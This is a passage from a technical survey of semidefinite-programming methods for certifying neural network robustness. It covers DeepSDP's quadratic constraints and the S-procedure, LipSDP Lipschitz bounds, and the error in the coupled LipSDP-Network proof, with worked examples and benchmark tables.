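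Exact verification also made progress that year. Tjeng and Tedrake used mixed-integer programming, which searches over the states of the ReLUs. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, they certified an error of at most 30% on the network trained with the gradient bound, while the semidefinite program certified at most 20%. But they also certified errors of 4.4% and 7.2% on convolutional networks trained by Wong and Kolter's method and by adversarial training, respectively. Those errors are lower mainly because convolutional networks are more robust to begin with. The semidefinite program can in principle handle such networks by writing each convolution as a large ordinary layer, but the resulting matrix was too big for the solvers available.

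Certification was slow even for the small networks. The lifted matrix for the adversarially trained network has 1,135 rows, one for each input and hidden neuron plus one for the constant, which gives it about 645,000 distinct entries. A general-purpose solver on a four-core processor needed about 25 minutes per image, compared with five minutes for the linear program. At that rate, a single machine would take about 17 days to process 1,000 images with the semidefinite program. One conference reviewer of Raghunathan and colleagues' paper doubted that the method would ever scale beyond toy problems. Another recommended acceptance because the method was the first to verify independently trained MNIST networks at a radius as large as 0.1.

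## 2019: Quadratic constraints and the S-procedure

Control engineers often have to prove that a system behaves well even though one of its parts is nonlinear or only partly understood. A standard technique in robust control replaces that part with quadratic inequalities that its inputs and outputs always satisfy. Anything that follows from the inequalities also holds for the real system. In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) applied this technique to neural networks by replacing the activation functions with such inequalities. They named the resulting semidefinite program DeepSDP.

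DeepSDP is closely related by duality to the 2018 lifted program and replaces its large matrix of products with a list of multipliers. It also covers activation functions other than the ReLU and includes a constraint on pairs of neurons that the 2018 program lacks.

### Quadratic constraints for the input set

A set of inputs satisfies the quadratic constraint (QC) of a symmetric matrix $R$ if

$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} R\begin{pmatrix}x\\1\end{pmatrix}\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every } x \text{ in the set.}$$

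The 1 below $x$ lets the inequality include linear and constant terms. Points outside the set may also satisfy the inequality, so one QC describes a region that contains the set. Any sum of valid matrices with non-negative weights is also valid, so the valid matrices for each set form a cone. The semidefinite program can search this cone for the matrix that gives the best bound for the network.

For a box with $l_k\le x_k\le u_k$, the constraints are $(x_k-l_k)(u_k-x_k)\ge0$, as in the 2018 program. Multiplying each product by a number $\gamma_k\ge0$, adding them up and doubling the result gives the matrix

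$$R=\begin{pmatrix}-2\Gamma&\Gamma(l+u)\\(l+u)^\top\Gamma&-2\,l^\top\Gamma u\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Gamma=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma).$$

These $d$ products describe the box exactly. Multiplying any two of the box's $2d$ linear inequalities also gives a valid constraint, for a total of $2d^2-d$. Fazlyab and colleagues found in their computations that the additional constraints did not tighten the bounds.

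The $\ell_2$ ball needs only one multiplier $\mu\ge0$, on the inequality $\epsilon^2-\|x-\bar x\|_2^2\ge0$, and a general ellipsoid works the same way. This gives a route to probabilistic guarantees, which Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, worked out for inputs with random noise of unlimited size. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random vector with $d$ coordinates, mean $\mu_x$ and covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

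$$(x-\mu_x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_x)\ \le\ \frac{d}{1-p}$$

with probability at least $p$. If a certificate covers this ellipsoid, the label stays the same with probability at least $p$, whatever the shape of the distribution.

### Quadratic constraints for activation functions

The definition for a function is the same, applied to its graph. A layer $\phi$ satisfies the QC of a matrix $Q$ if

$$\begin{pmatrix}a\\\phi(a)\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} Q\begin{pmatrix}a\\\phi(a)\\1\end{pmatrix}\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every } a .$$

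Three general properties of activation functions produce such constraints. A function is sector-bounded if its graph lies between two lines through the origin with slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which means that $z=\varphi(a)$ satisfies

$$(z-\alpha a)(z-\beta a)\le0 .$$

It is slope-restricted if the line through any two points of its graph has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For two points $(a,z)$ and $(a',z')$ this reads

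$$\big(z-z'-\alpha(a-a')\big)\big(z-z'-\beta(a-a')\big)\le0 .$$

If an activation function's output always lies between two numbers, the box constraint applies to $z$. The ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) are both sector-bounded and slope-restricted with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-a})$, equals $\tfrac12$ at $a=0$, so it lies in no finite sector. Its slope lies between 0 and $\tfrac14$, so it is still slope-restricted with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its output lies between 0 and 1.

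For the ReLU, the sector condition $z(z-a)\le0$ is looser than necessary, because it allows the whole sector while the graph lies only on its two edges. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore use the same exact description as Raghunathan and colleagues: $z(z-a)=0$, $z\ge0$ and $z\ge a$. The last two constraints are linear, and a QC can include them because of the constant 1 in its definition.

The new constraint links two neurons. Let neurons $i$ and $j$ have inputs $a_i,a_j$ and outputs $z_i,z_j$ when the network processes a single $x$. Both neurons apply the same function, so $(a_i,z_i)$ and $(a_j,z_j)$ are two points on one graph, and the slope restriction applies to them:

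$$(z_i-z_j)\big(z_i-z_j-(a_i-a_j)\big)\ \le\ 0 .$$

The neurons may belong to different layers as long as both layers use the same activation function. (The analogous constraint on the differences between two inputs, which a Lipschitz bound would need, is false.)

Expanding the product and using $z_i^2=z_ia_i$ and $z_j^2=z_ja_j$ turns this into

$$z_i(z_j-a_j)+z_j(z_i-a_i)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

For ordinary numbers, this inequality adds no restriction, because all four factors are non-negative. But in a relaxation, the products are separate unknowns, and the inequality limits them. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) translates the pair constraint into two constraints, one for each product. This is a slightly stronger condition, because expanding the pair constraint limits only the sum of the products.

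A layer of ReLUs satisfies many more quadratic constraints than these. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, characterised all of those without a constant term. They write the $n$ inputs as $Dv$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the inputs' signs, $\pm1$, and the vector $v$ contains their absolute values. The outputs are then $\tfrac12(I+D)v$. Substituting both into the constraint gives a quadratic form $v^\top M_Dv$, which must be non-negative for every non-negative $v$, a property of $M_D$ called copositivity. A constraint is valid exactly when $M_D$ is copositive for all $2^n$ sign patterns. This is hard to check, so Vahedi Noori and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation in their computations.

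They also proved that the ReLU's mirror image, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$, satisfies every constraint in the complete set, because a quadratic form without linear terms has the same value at $(a,z)$ and $(-a,-z)$. DeepSDP rules out the mirror image with the linear constraint $z\ge0$.

### Fixing the stable neurons

The ReLU constraints above hold for every real input $a$. Interval bounds may show that some neurons are stable inside the ball, meaning they are always active or always inactive there. The inequality $z_i\ge a_i$ then becomes $z_i=a_i$ for a stably active neuron, and $z_i\ge0$ becomes $z_i=0$ for a stably inactive one. If two neurons are both stably active or both stably inactive, the slope between their points is exactly 1 or 0, respectively, so their pair constraint also holds with equality.

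The multiplier on an inequality must be non-negative, but the multiplier on an equation can have either sign, and this wider choice can only improve the bound. In the two-neuron example from the previous sections, $z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, both neurons are inactive at the clean input $(-1,0)$ with $\epsilon=0.1$. The 2018 form of the lifted program bounds $z_1+z_2$ by 0.01 there, while a multiplier of $-1$ on each equation $z_i=0$ gives a bound of exactly 0.

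The matrix $Q$ follows from adding up the scalar constraints. Give each neuron its own sector $[\alpha_i,\beta_i]$, equal to $[0,1]$ if it is unstable, $[1,1]$ if it is active and $[0,0]$ if it is inactive. Every neuron then satisfies $(z_i-\alpha_ia_i)(z_i-\beta_ia_i)=0$, and the weighted sum is

$$\sum_i\Big[-\lambda_i(z_i-\alpha_ia_i)(z_i-\beta_ia_i)+\nu_i(z_i-a_i)+\eta_iz_i\Big]-\sum_{i<j}\lambda_{ij}(z_i-z_j)(z_i-z_j-a_i+a_j)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

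Here $\lambda_i$ may have any sign, and the other multipliers are non-negative except where the constraint holds with equality. Let $e_i$ be the $i$-th unit vector and write $T=\sum_{i<j}\lambda_{ij}(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top$. Doubling the sum and collecting the coefficients gives

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}-2\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_i\beta_i\lambda_i)&\mathrm{diag}((\alpha_i+\beta_i)\lambda_i)+T&-\nu\\ \cdot&-2\big(\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)+T\big)&\nu+\eta\\ \cdot&\cdot&0\end{pmatrix},$$

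where the dots stand for the transposes of the entries above the diagonal.

In Lemma 4 of Fazlyab and colleagues, the local version of the ReLU constraint, the middle block is printed as $-2T$, apparently a misprint that omits $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)$. For a single unstable neuron with $\nu=\eta=0$, the printed matrix would imply $2\lambda a z\ge0$ for a $\lambda$ of either sign, which is false at $a=z=1$ and $\lambda=-1$. The $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)$ term appears in their global version of the lemma, and their paper on probabilistic verification has an equivalent term.

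A later tutorial by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, describes an unstable ReLU over an interval $[l,u]$ differently. Let $h(a)=u(a-l)/(u-l)$ be the top side of the triangle relaxation. The graph of the ReLU over the interval is then exactly the set of points with

$$z(z-a)=0,\qquad z\big(z-h(a)\big)\le0,\qquad (z-a)\big(z-h(a)\big)\le0 .$$

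These three quadratic constraints replace four separate ones, since they also enforce $l\le a\le u$. If $z=0$, the third constraint requires $a\,h(a)\le0$, which holds only for $a$ between $l$ and 0. If $z=a$, the second constraint holds only for $a$ between 0 and $u$.

### The S-procedure and the one-layer certificate

What remains is to derive a statement about the network's output from all these inequalities. The S-procedure is a method for showing that one quadratic inequality follows from others. Suppose that $g_k(w)=w^\top G_kw$ is non-negative for $k=1,\dots,m$, and that the goal is to show $g_0(w)=w^\top G_0w\ge0$. It is enough to find non-negative multipliers $\tau_k$ for which $G_0-\sum_k\tau_kG_k$ is positive semidefinite, because then

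$$g_0(w)\ \ge\ \sum_k\tau_kg_k(w)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

With a single constraint ($m=1$), such a multiplier exists whenever the implication is true, provided that some point satisfies the constraint strictly. With more constraints, the implication may be true even when no such multipliers exist, which is one reason the certificates are incomplete.

Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W^1z+b^1$ with $z=\phi(W^0x+b^0)$. All the constraints have to refer to the same vector, for which Fazlyab and colleagues use $w=(x,z,1)$. Three matrices extract from $w$ what each constraint needs:

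$$F_{\rm in}w=\begin{pmatrix}x\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad F_{\rm mid}\,w=\begin{pmatrix}W^0x+b^0\\z\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad F_{\rm out}w=\begin{pmatrix}x\\W^1z+b^1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $M_{\rm in}(R)=F_{\rm in}^\top RF_{\rm in}$, $M_{\rm mid}(Q)=F_{\rm mid}^\top QF_{\rm mid}$ and $M_{\rm out}(S)=F_{\rm out}^\top SF_{\rm out}$. The matrix $S$ encodes the property to prove, namely that

$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\f(x)\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} S\begin{pmatrix}x\\f(x)\\1\end{pmatrix}\ \le\ 0 .$$

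The theorem states that this property holds for every $x$ in the input set if some valid $R$ and $Q$ satisfy

$$M_{\rm in}(R)+M_{\rm mid}(Q)+M_{\rm out}(S)\ \preceq\ 0,$$

where $\preceq0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. (The original notation for $R$ is $P$, which here stands for the lifted matrix.)

The proof takes any $x$ in the set, computes the true activations $z$ and multiplies the matrix inequality by $w^\top$ from the left and $w$ from the right. The result is

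$$w^\top M_{\rm in}(R)\,w+w^\top M_{\rm mid}(Q)\,w+w^\top M_{\rm out}(S)\,w\ \le\ 0 .$$

The first term is the QC of the input set evaluated at $x$, and the second is the QC of the activation function evaluated at $W^0x+b^0$, so both are non-negative. The third term must therefore be at most zero, which is the property to prove.

### Several layers

For a network with $L$ hidden layers, $w$ contains the input and the activations of every layer, $w=(x^0,x^1,\dots,x^L,1)$. The matrix $F_{\rm mid}$ maps $w$ to the inputs and outputs of all neurons and the constant 1. One matrix $Q$ covers every neuron as if the whole network were a single layer, so the theorem and its proof apply unchanged. This requires the same activation function in every layer, but it lets the pair constraint link neurons in different layers.

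The tutorial gives each layer its own matrix $Q^k$ and adds up the contributions. Different layers can then use different activation functions, but the constraints no longer couple pairs of neurons in different layers. The remaining terms link only neighbouring layers, so many entries of the matrix inequality are zero, which the sparse versions of DeepSDP exploit.

### From a yes-or-no test to a bound on the margin

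Suppose that the property to prove is $c^\top f(x)\le d$. The matching matrix is

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&c\\0&c^\top&-2d\end{pmatrix},$$

since its quadratic form equals $2\big(c^\top f(x)-d\big)$. The matrix inequality is linear in $d$ as well as in all the multipliers. So $d$ can itself be an unknown, and minimising it is a semidefinite program whose optimum is the best upper bound on $c^\top f$ that these constraints can prove.

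For a classifier, let $c$ have entry 1 for the rival class $j$, $-1$ for the correct class $y$ and 0 elsewhere. Then $c^\top f(x)$ is the negated margin, so the worst-case margin $m_j$ is at least $-d$.

The tutorial suggests replacing the separate programs for the rival classes with a single one. The first step is to find the largest ellipsoid that is centred at $f(\bar x)$ and contains only score vectors in which the correct class scores highest. The second is to prove a single quadratic property, namely that the network maps the whole ball into this ellipsoid. The test is stricter than necessary, because scores can leave the ellipsoid without changing the label.

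### Duality with the lifted program

DeepSDP does not contain the lifted matrix $P$, but the two are linked. Write each constraint as $w^\top G_kw\ge0$. In the lifted program it becomes the linear constraint $\langle G_k,P\rangle\ge0$ on the matrix $P$ that replaces $ww^\top$. Let $C$ be the matrix of the objective, so that $w^\top Cw=c^\top f(x)$, and let $E$ have a single 1 in the position of the constant. The two programs are

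$$\begin{aligned}\text{lifted:}\quad&\max_P\ \langle C,P\rangle &&\text{subject to } \langle G_k,P\rangle\ge0,\ \langle E,P\rangle=1,\ P\succeq0,\\ \text{DeepSDP:}\quad&\min_{d,\tau}\ d &&\text{subject to } N=dE-C-\textstyle\sum_k\tau_kG_k\succeq0,\ \tau_k\ge0 .\end{aligned}$$

The matrix $N$ is $-\tfrac12$ times the sum $M_{\rm in}+M_{\rm mid}+M_{\rm out}$, so the constraint on $N$ is the theorem's condition. The second program is the dual of the first, so by weak duality DeepSDP's bound with the same constraints is never lower than the optimum of the lifted program. The two values are usually equal, and a strictly feasible point guarantees that they are.

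Any difference in tightness comes from the lists of constraints. Brown and colleagues rewrote DeepSDP and the 2018 program in a common form to compare them. DeepSDP includes products between different neurons through the pair constraint, but their version of it omits the quadratic limits that the 2018 program places on the hidden activations. The framework would allow these limits, since they are the box constraint for bounded outputs.

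The dual form has far fewer unknowns. For the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2018, DeepSDP without the pair constraint would need 1,834 multipliers, one per input and three per hidden neuron, while the lifted matrix has about 645,000 entries. But the matrix $N$ is as large as the lifted matrix, and including every pair of hidden neurons would add 61,075 multipliers.

### The two-neuron example by hand

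The two-neuron example is small enough to write out such a certificate in full. At the clean input $(0,0)$, $|x_1|\le\epsilon$ and $|x_2|\le\epsilon$. The lifted program gives the bound $(1+\sqrt2)\epsilon$, and three different multipliers prove it:

- $\lambda=\dfrac{1}{\sqrt2\,\epsilon}\approx\dfrac{0.707}{\epsilon}$ on both equations $z_i(z_i-a_i)=0$, where $a_1=x_1+x_2$ and $a_2=x_1-x_2$;
- $\gamma_1=\dfrac{2+\sqrt2}{4\epsilon}\approx\dfrac{0.854}{\epsilon}$ on $\epsilon^2-x_1^2\ge0$;
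- $\gamma_2=\dfrac{\sqrt2}{4\epsilon}\approx\dfrac{0.354}{\epsilon}$ on $\epsilon^2-x_2^2\ge0$.

The inequalities $z_i\ge0$ and $z_i\ge a_i$ get multiplier zero. Subtracting the weighted constraints from $d-(z_1+z_2)$ must leave a quadratic function that is never negative. That function is

$$d-z_1-z_2-\gamma_1(\epsilon^2-x_1^2)-\gamma_2(\epsilon^2-x_2^2)+\lambda\big(z_1^2+z_2^2-z_1a_1-z_2a_2\big).$$

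It splits into two parts if we write $s=z_1+z_2$ and $t=z_1-z_2$. Then $z_1^2+z_2^2=\tfrac12(s^2+t^2)$ and $z_1a_1+z_2a_2=x_1s+x_2t$. The terms with $t$ and $x_2$ are $\tfrac\lambda2t^2-\lambda x_2t+\gamma_2x_2^2$, and because $\gamma_2=\tfrac\lambda2$ they form the square $\tfrac\lambda2(t-x_2)^2$. Completing the square in $s$ uses up another $\tfrac\lambda2x_1^2$ and leaves $\tfrac1{2\epsilon}x_1^2-x_1$ plus a constant. With $d=(1+\sqrt2)\epsilon$ the constant is exactly what the last square needs, and the whole expression becomes

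$$\frac\lambda2\big(z_1+z_2-x_1-\sqrt2\,\epsilon\big)^2+\frac\lambda2\big(z_1-z_2-x_2\big)^2+\frac1{2\epsilon}\big(x_1-\epsilon\big)^2 .$$

A sum of squares is never negative, so $z_1+z_2\le(1+\sqrt2)\epsilon$ for every input in the box. Rounding the multipliers to 0.707, 0.854 and 0.354 (each divided by $\epsilon$) raises the best provable bound only from $2.4142\epsilon$ to $2.4147\epsilon$, and the rounded multipliers still give a complete proof.

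The pair constraint does not bring the bound closer to the true maximum of $2\epsilon$. The optimal lifted matrix for $\epsilon=1$ from the previous section has $P[z_1z_2]=P[z_1x_1]=P[z_2x_1]\approx1.21$, $P[z_1x_2]=0.5$ and $P[z_2x_2]=-0.5$. Both products in the expanded pair constraint, $z_1(z_2-a_2)$ and $z_2(z_1-a_1)$, therefore equal 0.5, and their sum is 1. The matrix strictly satisfies the pair constraint, so it remains feasible after the constraint is added. By weak duality, no choice of multipliers can prove a bound below $(1+\sqrt2)\epsilon$.

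### Tanh and sigmoid

For the ReLU, the quadratic constraints describe the graph exactly, and looseness enters only when the S-procedure combines them. For smooth functions such as tanh, the constraints are already loose before that step, because the graph runs through the interior of the sector. The sector constraint for tanh only requires the output to lie between the lines $0$ and $a$, which many other functions also satisfy.

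Bounds on the neuron's input also tighten this constraint. The ratio $\tanh(a)/a$ is 1 at zero and falls as $a$ moves away from zero. Over an interval $[l,u]$ that contains zero, the sector therefore narrows to slopes between $\min(\tanh(l)/l,\ \tanh(u)/u)$ and 1. For $[-1,1]$, the slopes range from 0.762 to 1. At $a=0.5$, the constraint then allows outputs from 0.381 to 0.5, while the true value is 0.462. Fazlyab and colleagues suggest intersecting several sectors centred at different points of the curve for a closer fit. The sigmoid equals $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(a/2)$, so the same sectors apply to it after a shift and a rescaling.

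### Experiments on random networks

Fazlyab and colleagues tested DeepSDP on random ReLU networks with ten inputs and one output. They generated 100 networks for each depth, drawing weights and biases from a normal distribution. They then bounded each network's output over an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.2 around the all-ones vector. They compared DeepSDP with an exact mixed-integer solver, the lifted program of Raghunathan and colleagues, and the linear program of Wong and Kolter. The table shows the average upper bounds, with average running times in brackets. The linear program took negligible time.

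| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | Lifted SDP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 (0.04 s) | 1.12 (0.8 s) | 1.13 (0.6 s) | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 (26 s) | 2.52 (8 s) | 2.74 (5 s) | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 (34 s) | 12.21 (31 s) | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 (79 s) | 54.15 (95 s) | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 (165 s) | 266.3 (208 s) | 3004.9 |

With one hidden layer, the semidefinite bounds from DeepSDP and the lifted program are both within about 6% of the exact value, while the linear program's bound is 69% too high. With two layers, DeepSDP's bound is 24% too high, the lifted program's is 34% too high, and the linear program's is almost four times the exact value. DeepSDP's advantage over the lifted program grows with depth, from 1% at one layer to 18% at five.

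There are no exact values beyond two layers, so it is unclear how loose the semidefinite bounds are for deeper networks. The bounds more than quadruple with each extra layer, but part of that growth may reflect growth in the exact values, since the exact value nearly doubles from one layer to two. The networks are untrained, and the experiments include no image classifier and no certified accuracy, so they do not show whether DeepSDP would have certified more MNIST images than the 2018 program did.

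Brown and colleagues separately compared DeepSDP with the lifted program on 100 random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons. DeepSDP's bound was exact for some of the networks, while the lifted program's was never exact. The averages above suggest a smaller difference for one layer, but they come from much larger networks.

Fazlyab and colleagues saw no loss of tightness when they left out the pair constraint for neurons in the same layer, which agrees with the two-neuron example. Applying it to neurons in different layers tightened the bounds considerably, especially in deep networks, but most individual pairs were redundant. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, so including all of them is impractical even for medium-sized networks. Fazlyab and colleagues left open how to tell in advance which pairs are worth including.

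They also applied DeepSDP to a control problem. They trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons to imitate a controller for a system with two state variables, and added two ReLU layers to keep its output within the permitted range. DeepSDP bounded the states the system could reach in one step from anywhere in a box around the origin. For the box in which both variables are at most 0.65 in absolute value, the bound lay inside the box, so a system that starts in the box never leaves it.

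## From 2019: Global Lipschitz bounds and how they differ from pointwise certificates

DeepSDP has to solve a new semidefinite program for every input and every rival class. One program per network is enough if it bounds the global Lipschitz constant, because that constant limits how fast the scores can change anywhere in the input space. The 2018 gradient bound already worked this way for networks with one hidden layer. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which applies quadratic constraints to pairs of inputs to bound the constant for networks of any depth.

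### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

A number $L$ is a Lipschitz bound for a function $g$ if

$$|g(x)-g(x')|\ \le\ L\,\|x-x'\|\qquad\text{for all } x \text{ and } x',$$

and the smallest such number is the Lipschitz constant. (In this section $L$ no longer stands for the number of layers.) Let $g=f_y-f_j$ be the margin over a rival class $j$, and let $m=g(\bar x)$ be its value at the clean input. Every $x$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $\bar x$ then has a margin of at least $m-L\epsilon$, so class $j$ cannot overtake the correct class while

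$$\epsilon<\frac mL .$$

The bound $L$ is the same at every input, and finding $m$ takes one evaluation of the network.

A network with ten classes has 45 pairwise score differences, each with its own Lipschitz constant. Fazlyab and colleagues compute a single bound $L$ on the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector in the $\ell_2$ norm. If the scores change by a vector $\Delta$, the margin changes by $\Delta_y-\Delta_j$, which is at most $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2$, so the certified radius becomes $m/(\sqrt2L)$. This takes one semidefinite program instead of 45, but the radius is never larger than the one from separate constants. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) treats the general case in which an $\ell_p$ norm measures both inputs and scores. By Hölder's inequality, the factor $\sqrt2$ then becomes $2^{1-1/p}$.

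### Quadratic constraints on differences

Run the network on two arbitrary inputs $x$ and $x'$, and write $\Delta$ in front of a quantity for the difference between its two values. For an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, such as the ReLU, each neuron satisfies

$$\Delta z\,(\Delta z-\Delta a)\ \le\ 0 .$$

Fazlyab and colleagues call this an incremental quadratic constraint. It contains less information than the DeepSDP constraints on a ReLU at a single input. The inequalities $z\ge0$ and $z\ge a$ have no counterpart because differences can have either sign. The equation $z(z-a)=0$ has none because, if a neuron is inactive at $x$ and active at $x'$, the ratio $\Delta z/\Delta a$ can be any number between 0 and 1. The biases cancel, so $\Delta a=W^0\Delta x$.

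For a network $f(x)=W^1z+b^1$ with one hidden layer, give each neuron a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$ and put the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix $T$. LipSDP minimises $\rho$ subject to

$$\begin{pmatrix}-\rho I&W^{0\top}T\\ TW^0&-2T+W^{1\top}W^1\end{pmatrix}\ \preceq\ 0 .$$

The proof is another use of the S-procedure. Multiplying the matrix from both sides by the vector $(\Delta x,\Delta z)$ gives

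$$2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta z_i(\Delta a_i-\Delta z_i)\;+\;\|\Delta f\|_2^2\;-\;\rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2\ \le\ 0 .$$

The incremental constraints make the sum non-negative, so $\|\Delta f\|_2\le\sqrt\rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2$ and $L=\sqrt\rho$ is a valid bound. For deeper networks, Fazlyab and colleagues stack the activations of all layers into one vector, as in DeepSDP.

A function of one variable shows what the program gains and what it misses. Let

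$$h(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2).$$

It is 0 up to $x=-1$, rises with slope 1 until $x=2$ and stays at 3 from there on, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The simplest upper bound multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices. Here both norms are $\sqrt2$, and the bound is 2. LipSDP with $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$ finds the exact constant, because

$$\Delta x^2-\Delta h^2=2\,\Delta z_1(\Delta x-\Delta z_1)+2\,\Delta z_2(\Delta x-\Delta z_2)+(\Delta x-\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)^2\ \ge\ 0 .$$

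The biases 1 and $-2$ appear nowhere in this certificate. LipSDP therefore also returns 1 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is always zero.

The bound is also loose because the constraints let all neurons have slope 1 at the same time, even if no input activates them all. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but LipSDP returns 2. More generally, LipSDP's bound is never below the spectral norm of the product of all weight matrices, which is the Lipschitz constant of the network with every ReLU replaced by the identity.

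In their experiments, Fazlyab and colleagues treated the norm of the product of the weight matrices as a lower bound on the true constant. On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, they found that LipSDP gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods and concluded that these bounds almost coincide with the true constants. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, however, the norm of the product is 2 and the true constant is 1. So for ReLU networks, a bound close to this norm may still be well above the true constant.

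### Why pairs of neurons cannot be coupled

The original paper offers three versions of the program. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which is faster and less tight. LipSDP-Network was supposed to be the most accurate. It adds the pair constraint from DeepSDP, applied to differences:

$$(\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j)\big(\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j-(\Delta a_i-\Delta a_j)\big)\ \le\ 0 .$$

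The pair constraint is valid at a single input because $(a_i,z_i)$ and $(a_j,z_j)$ lie on the same graph, but the changes $(\Delta a_i,\Delta z_i)$ and $(\Delta a_j,\Delta z_j)$ need not lie on a common graph. For example, if one ReLU's input moves from $-2$ to $-1$ and another's moves from $1$ to $2$, both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 0 and 1. The left-hand side of the constraint is then $(0-1)(0-1-0)=1$, so the inequality fails.

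These are the two neurons of $h$ as $x$ moves from 0 to 1. Their inputs always change by the same amount, so the pair constraint would force their outputs to change by the same amount too. The coupled program would then certify a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a function that rises from 0 to 3.

The published proof wrongly applies a lemma that requires every neuron to have the same function. It first shifts each neuron's activation function to pass through the origin, giving $\delta\mapsto\varphi(a_i+\delta)-\varphi(a_i)$, and these shifted functions differ whenever the neurons start from different inputs. For example, the shifted ReLU is flat until $\delta=2$ for a neuron starting from $-2$, but rises immediately for one starting from 1.

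Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, exposed the error with a network of two tanh neurons,

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5 .$$

Between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ it stays within 0.0843 of the cosine, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. If $T$ contains only the coupling between the two neurons, the matrix inequality holds for every positive $\rho$, however small. With separate multipliers, the program returns a bound of 1, which is valid and fairly tight. Pauli and colleagues also gave a pair of ReLUs that violates the lemma directly. They print $-2$ for an expression that should be non-negative, but the points they state give $-3$.

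Their correction is to allow only diagonal matrices $T$, which leaves LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer intact. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on LipSDP, still used the coupled version in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They built a faster solver for LipSDP with a parameter $\tau$ that sets how many neighbouring neurons the constraints couple. In a footnote, they explain that they learned of the counterexample after publication, that in general only $\tau=0$ gives a certificate, and that the claim in the LipSDP paper has since been amended. Their decomposition of the matrix remains correct, but the apparently tighter results from larger $\tau$ are not evidence of a better bound, because a program with false constraints can return a number below the true Lipschitz constant.

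### One constant for all inputs, or one bound for each ball

A pointwise certificate compares the inputs in one ball with the ball's centre, whereas a global Lipschitz constant has to hold for all pairs of inputs. The global constant therefore depends on the steepest part of the network, as the 2018 gradient bound does.

The two-neuron classifier from the earlier sections, whose rival class has the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, shows that either kind of bound can be tighter. The gradient's $\ell_1$ norm is 2 wherever a neuron is active, so 2 is the exact global Lipschitz constant for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The table gives each method's upper bound on the rise in the rival score over the box with $\epsilon=0.1$.

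| Method | Around $(0,0)$ | Around $(-1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | 0.2 | 0 |
| Exact global $\ell_\infty$ constant, 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LipSDP constant, converted from $\ell_2$ | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| Lifted SDP, 2018 form | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| Triangle LP | 0.3 | 0 |

At the origin, the global constant gives the exact answer, a tighter bound than either relaxation, because the network reaches its steepest slope inside that ball. For a large network, however, finding the exact constant is impractical. At $(-1,0)$, where the rival score does not change, the constant still allows a rise of 0.2. If the correct class scores 0.25, the margin is 0.25 at both inputs and the certified radius is 0.125. This equals the true robust radius at the origin, but the true radius at $(-1,0)$ is 0.625, five times as large.

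The third row of the table shows the effect of the norm. LipSDP bounds the $\ell_2$ constant, and its bound here, 2, is exact. To cover a box with $d$ input coordinates, Fazlyab and colleagues multiply the constant by $\sqrt d$, the ratio of the Euclidean distance from the center to a corner to the half-width of the box. With two inputs, this turns 2 into 2.83, and the bound no longer certifies the origin at $\epsilon=0.1$. For the $\ell_2$ ball of the same radius, LipSDP and the lifted program both give the exact value, 0.2. On MNIST the conversion divides the certified radius by 28. Pointwise programs avoid this loss because they take the box as a constraint.

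Pointwise programs also use the biases and the known interval of each neuron's input, so they can treat stable neurons exactly. A global program covers the whole input space, so it has no ball from which to compute such intervals, and every first-layer ReLU with a nonzero weight is unstable.

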